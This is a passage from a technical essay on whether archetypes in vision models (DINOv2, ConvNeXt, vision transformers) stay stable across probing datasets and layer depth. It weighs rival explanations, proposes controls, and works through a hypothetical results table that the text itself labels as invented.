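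In early layers, more than 48% did in every model, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. The share fell substantially in the late layers of the two classifiers, ConvNeXt and a supervised vision transformer. It stayed high in DINOv2 and in iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel.

This seems to conflict with the finding that colour labels had almost disappeared from DINOv2's last layer. But a neuron that responds to dogs on grass may be labelled "dog" even if it also responds to the green background. The two studies also used different sizes of DINOv2. Archetypes depend on distances between whole activations, so the neighbour test is probably the better guide to them. It suggests that colour and texture could still affect DINOv2's late archetypes.

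### Rival explanations for a curve over depth

Little published evidence shows how stability varies with depth, since the abstract of Wedenborg and colleagues' frozen-network study gives no score for any layer. Any measured curve of stability against depth will have several possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

#### Every image set contains edges and colours

Early archetypes may be stable because almost any set of photographs contains many colours and edges. If so, changing the objects in the photographs should have little effect on these archetypes, but restricting the colours should shift them.

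To test this, a researcher can take 20 images from each class, measure their colour warmth as Mahaut and Baroni did, and put each class's ten warmest in one set and ten coolest in the other, so that both sets have the same classes. The colour ranges will still overlap, because the coolest pictures of lemons may be warmer than the warmest pictures of whales, so the test may understate the effect.

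Tokens that encode position also make early layers more stable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes early features that are active only in particular rows, columns or patches. Subtracting the average token at each position, computed once on a reference set, removes most of this effect. If agreement between probing datasets then drops sharply, it came from the positions of the patches.

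An explanation based on small image regions suits convolutional networks better than transformers. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) points out that depth in a vision transformer does not measure how much of the image a token can draw on. Raghu and colleagues found that transformers learned to attend locally in their early layers when trained on a very large dataset, but not when trained only on ImageNet. Two networks can therefore have the same curve for different reasons.

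#### A classifier sorts images into its training classes

A classifier scores every image against a fixed list of classes, even when the image shows something absent from its training data. Activations in its late layers may therefore gather around the same extremes whatever the images are, which would make the archetypes in those layers stable.

One problem with this explanation is that an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, and ten archetypes cannot represent them all. If many classes are about equally extreme, small differences in how often they occur could determine which ones get an archetype, as with the corners of the hexagon. The explanation works best if the classes form a few large groups, or if K is close to the number of classes.

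It also requires the new images to cover many classes. A simple check is to count the network's predictions for each class. If a classifier assigns nearly all satellite photographs to five classes, those photographs cannot reveal the extremes for the other 995.

The main control is to repeat the test on a network with the same architecture that was trained without class labels. If sorting images into classes makes late-layer archetypes stable, they should be less stable in this network. The four transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues compared share one architecture but differ in both training images and objectives. A cleaner comparison would train two copies on the same images, one with labels and one without.

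#### The image set lacks some classes

Archetypes in late layers may instead be unstable because one image set lacks the classes that produce the extremes. If so, the archetypes that disappear should be those whose strongest images belong to the missing classes, and archetypes in early layers should hardly change.

The control is to put the missing images back a few at a time, replacing others so that the total stays the same. If agreement fell because the images were absent, the first few should restore most of it, but if it fell because of how often they occurred, it should return gradually as their share increases.

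Usefulness can fall while archetypes remain stable, so the loss of usefulness that Odonnat and colleagues found in late layers is not evidence for this explanation.

#### The same K covers some layers better than others

Ten archetypes may capture most of the variation in one layer but little in another, where the archetypes would depend more on the mix of images. Stability can therefore fall with depth simply because later activations are more varied. This is plausible because Dorszewski and colleagues found more neuron labels in late layers, though the number of labels does not measure the number of extremes.

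This explanation predicts that stability will follow the share of variance explained. A researcher can test this by choosing K at each layer so that the archetypes explain the same share, such as 60%, on the reference dataset. The researcher must then recompute the chance level and the refit baseline for each K.

#### Layers differ in dimension

Unrelated directions tend to have larger cosines, positive or negative, in spaces with fewer dimensions. For random directions in *d* dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√*d*, which is 0.06 in ResNet-50's first stage (256 channels) and 0.02 in its last (2,048 channels). This raises the chance level of the matching score in the first stage.

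The problem remains even though all of ViT-B/16's blocks have 768 dimensions. If an early block's activations vary along only about five directions, the standard deviation is about 0.45. The raw score may then fall with depth only because the activations spread into more directions. Chance correction should remove most of this decline.

Raghu and colleagues adjusted for unequal channel counts when they trained classifiers on ResNet layers. They divided the feature maps into patches and flattened each one, so that early layers supplied about as many numbers as the last. This improved accuracy only very slightly. Archetypes may be more sensitive to channel count, because the method for finding them depends directly on distances and angles.

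### Working through an invented curve

Suppose a researcher fits ten archetypes to the averaged patch tokens of a supervised 12-block transformer, once with 5,000 photographs of animals and once with 5,000 of artefacts. The numbers below are invented and given without confidence intervals for simplicity. The surviving share allows for chance and the refit baseline, as before.

| Block | Score between datasets | Chance | Refit baseline | Share that survives | Variance explained |
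|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 92% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 87% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 88% | 45% |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 89% | 40% |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 67% | 35% |
| 12 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 36% | 30% |

The raw score falls at every step, but up to block 7 the archetypes do not become steadily less stable. Over these blocks, the chance level falls from 0.70 to 0.30 and the refit baseline from 0.95 to 0.75, while the share that survives stays close to 90%. The decline in the raw score reflects the shape of the activations and the repeatability of the fits, and changing the images adds little to it.

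Stability still falls after block 7 with these corrections. The variance explained also falls, so the fixed number of archetypes, K, might be responsible. The researcher therefore repeats the test with the other controls and enough archetypes at each block to explain 60% of the variance. The table gives the share that survives.

| Comparison | Block 1 | Block 9 | Block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and artefacts, ten archetypes | 92% | 67% | 36% |
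| Animals and artefacts, 60% of variance explained | 93% | 86% | 48% |
| The same, with 250 images of each set exchanged | 93% | 90% | 81% |
| Two mixed sets of different classes | 94% | 92% | 89% |
| Warm and cool images of the same classes | 41% | 84% | 88% |
| Two mixed sets, in a transformer trained without labels | 93% | 90% | 87% |

At block 9, using more archetypes raises the share from 67% to 86%, so most of the drop there came from the fixed K. At block 12, the share rises only from 36% to 48%, so something other than the fixed K must explain the rest of the drop.

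Exchanging 250 images, or 5% of each set, raises agreement at block 12 to 81%. Animals are still rare in one set and artefacts in the other, so their complete absence explains the earlier disagreement better than their low frequency does. The comparison between mixed sets supports this, because its two sets share no classes but both contain animals and artefacts. The late archetypes in this example seem to need broad kinds of object rather than particular classes.

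Block 1 has the opposite pattern. Its archetypes hardly change between animals and artefacts, but only 41% of the agreement remains between warm and cool images. They are stable in the first comparison because both sets contain a similar range of colours. Someone who had tested only animals against artefacts might have wrongly concluded that the archetypes don't depend on the dataset.

There is little evidence that late layers are stable because they sort images into training classes. Sorting cannot make up for animals or artefacts missing from a probing set, and the transformer trained without labels is almost as stable between mixed sets as the classifier. The explanation could still hold for images outside the training classes, such as sketches or satellite photographs, which this invented experiment does not include.
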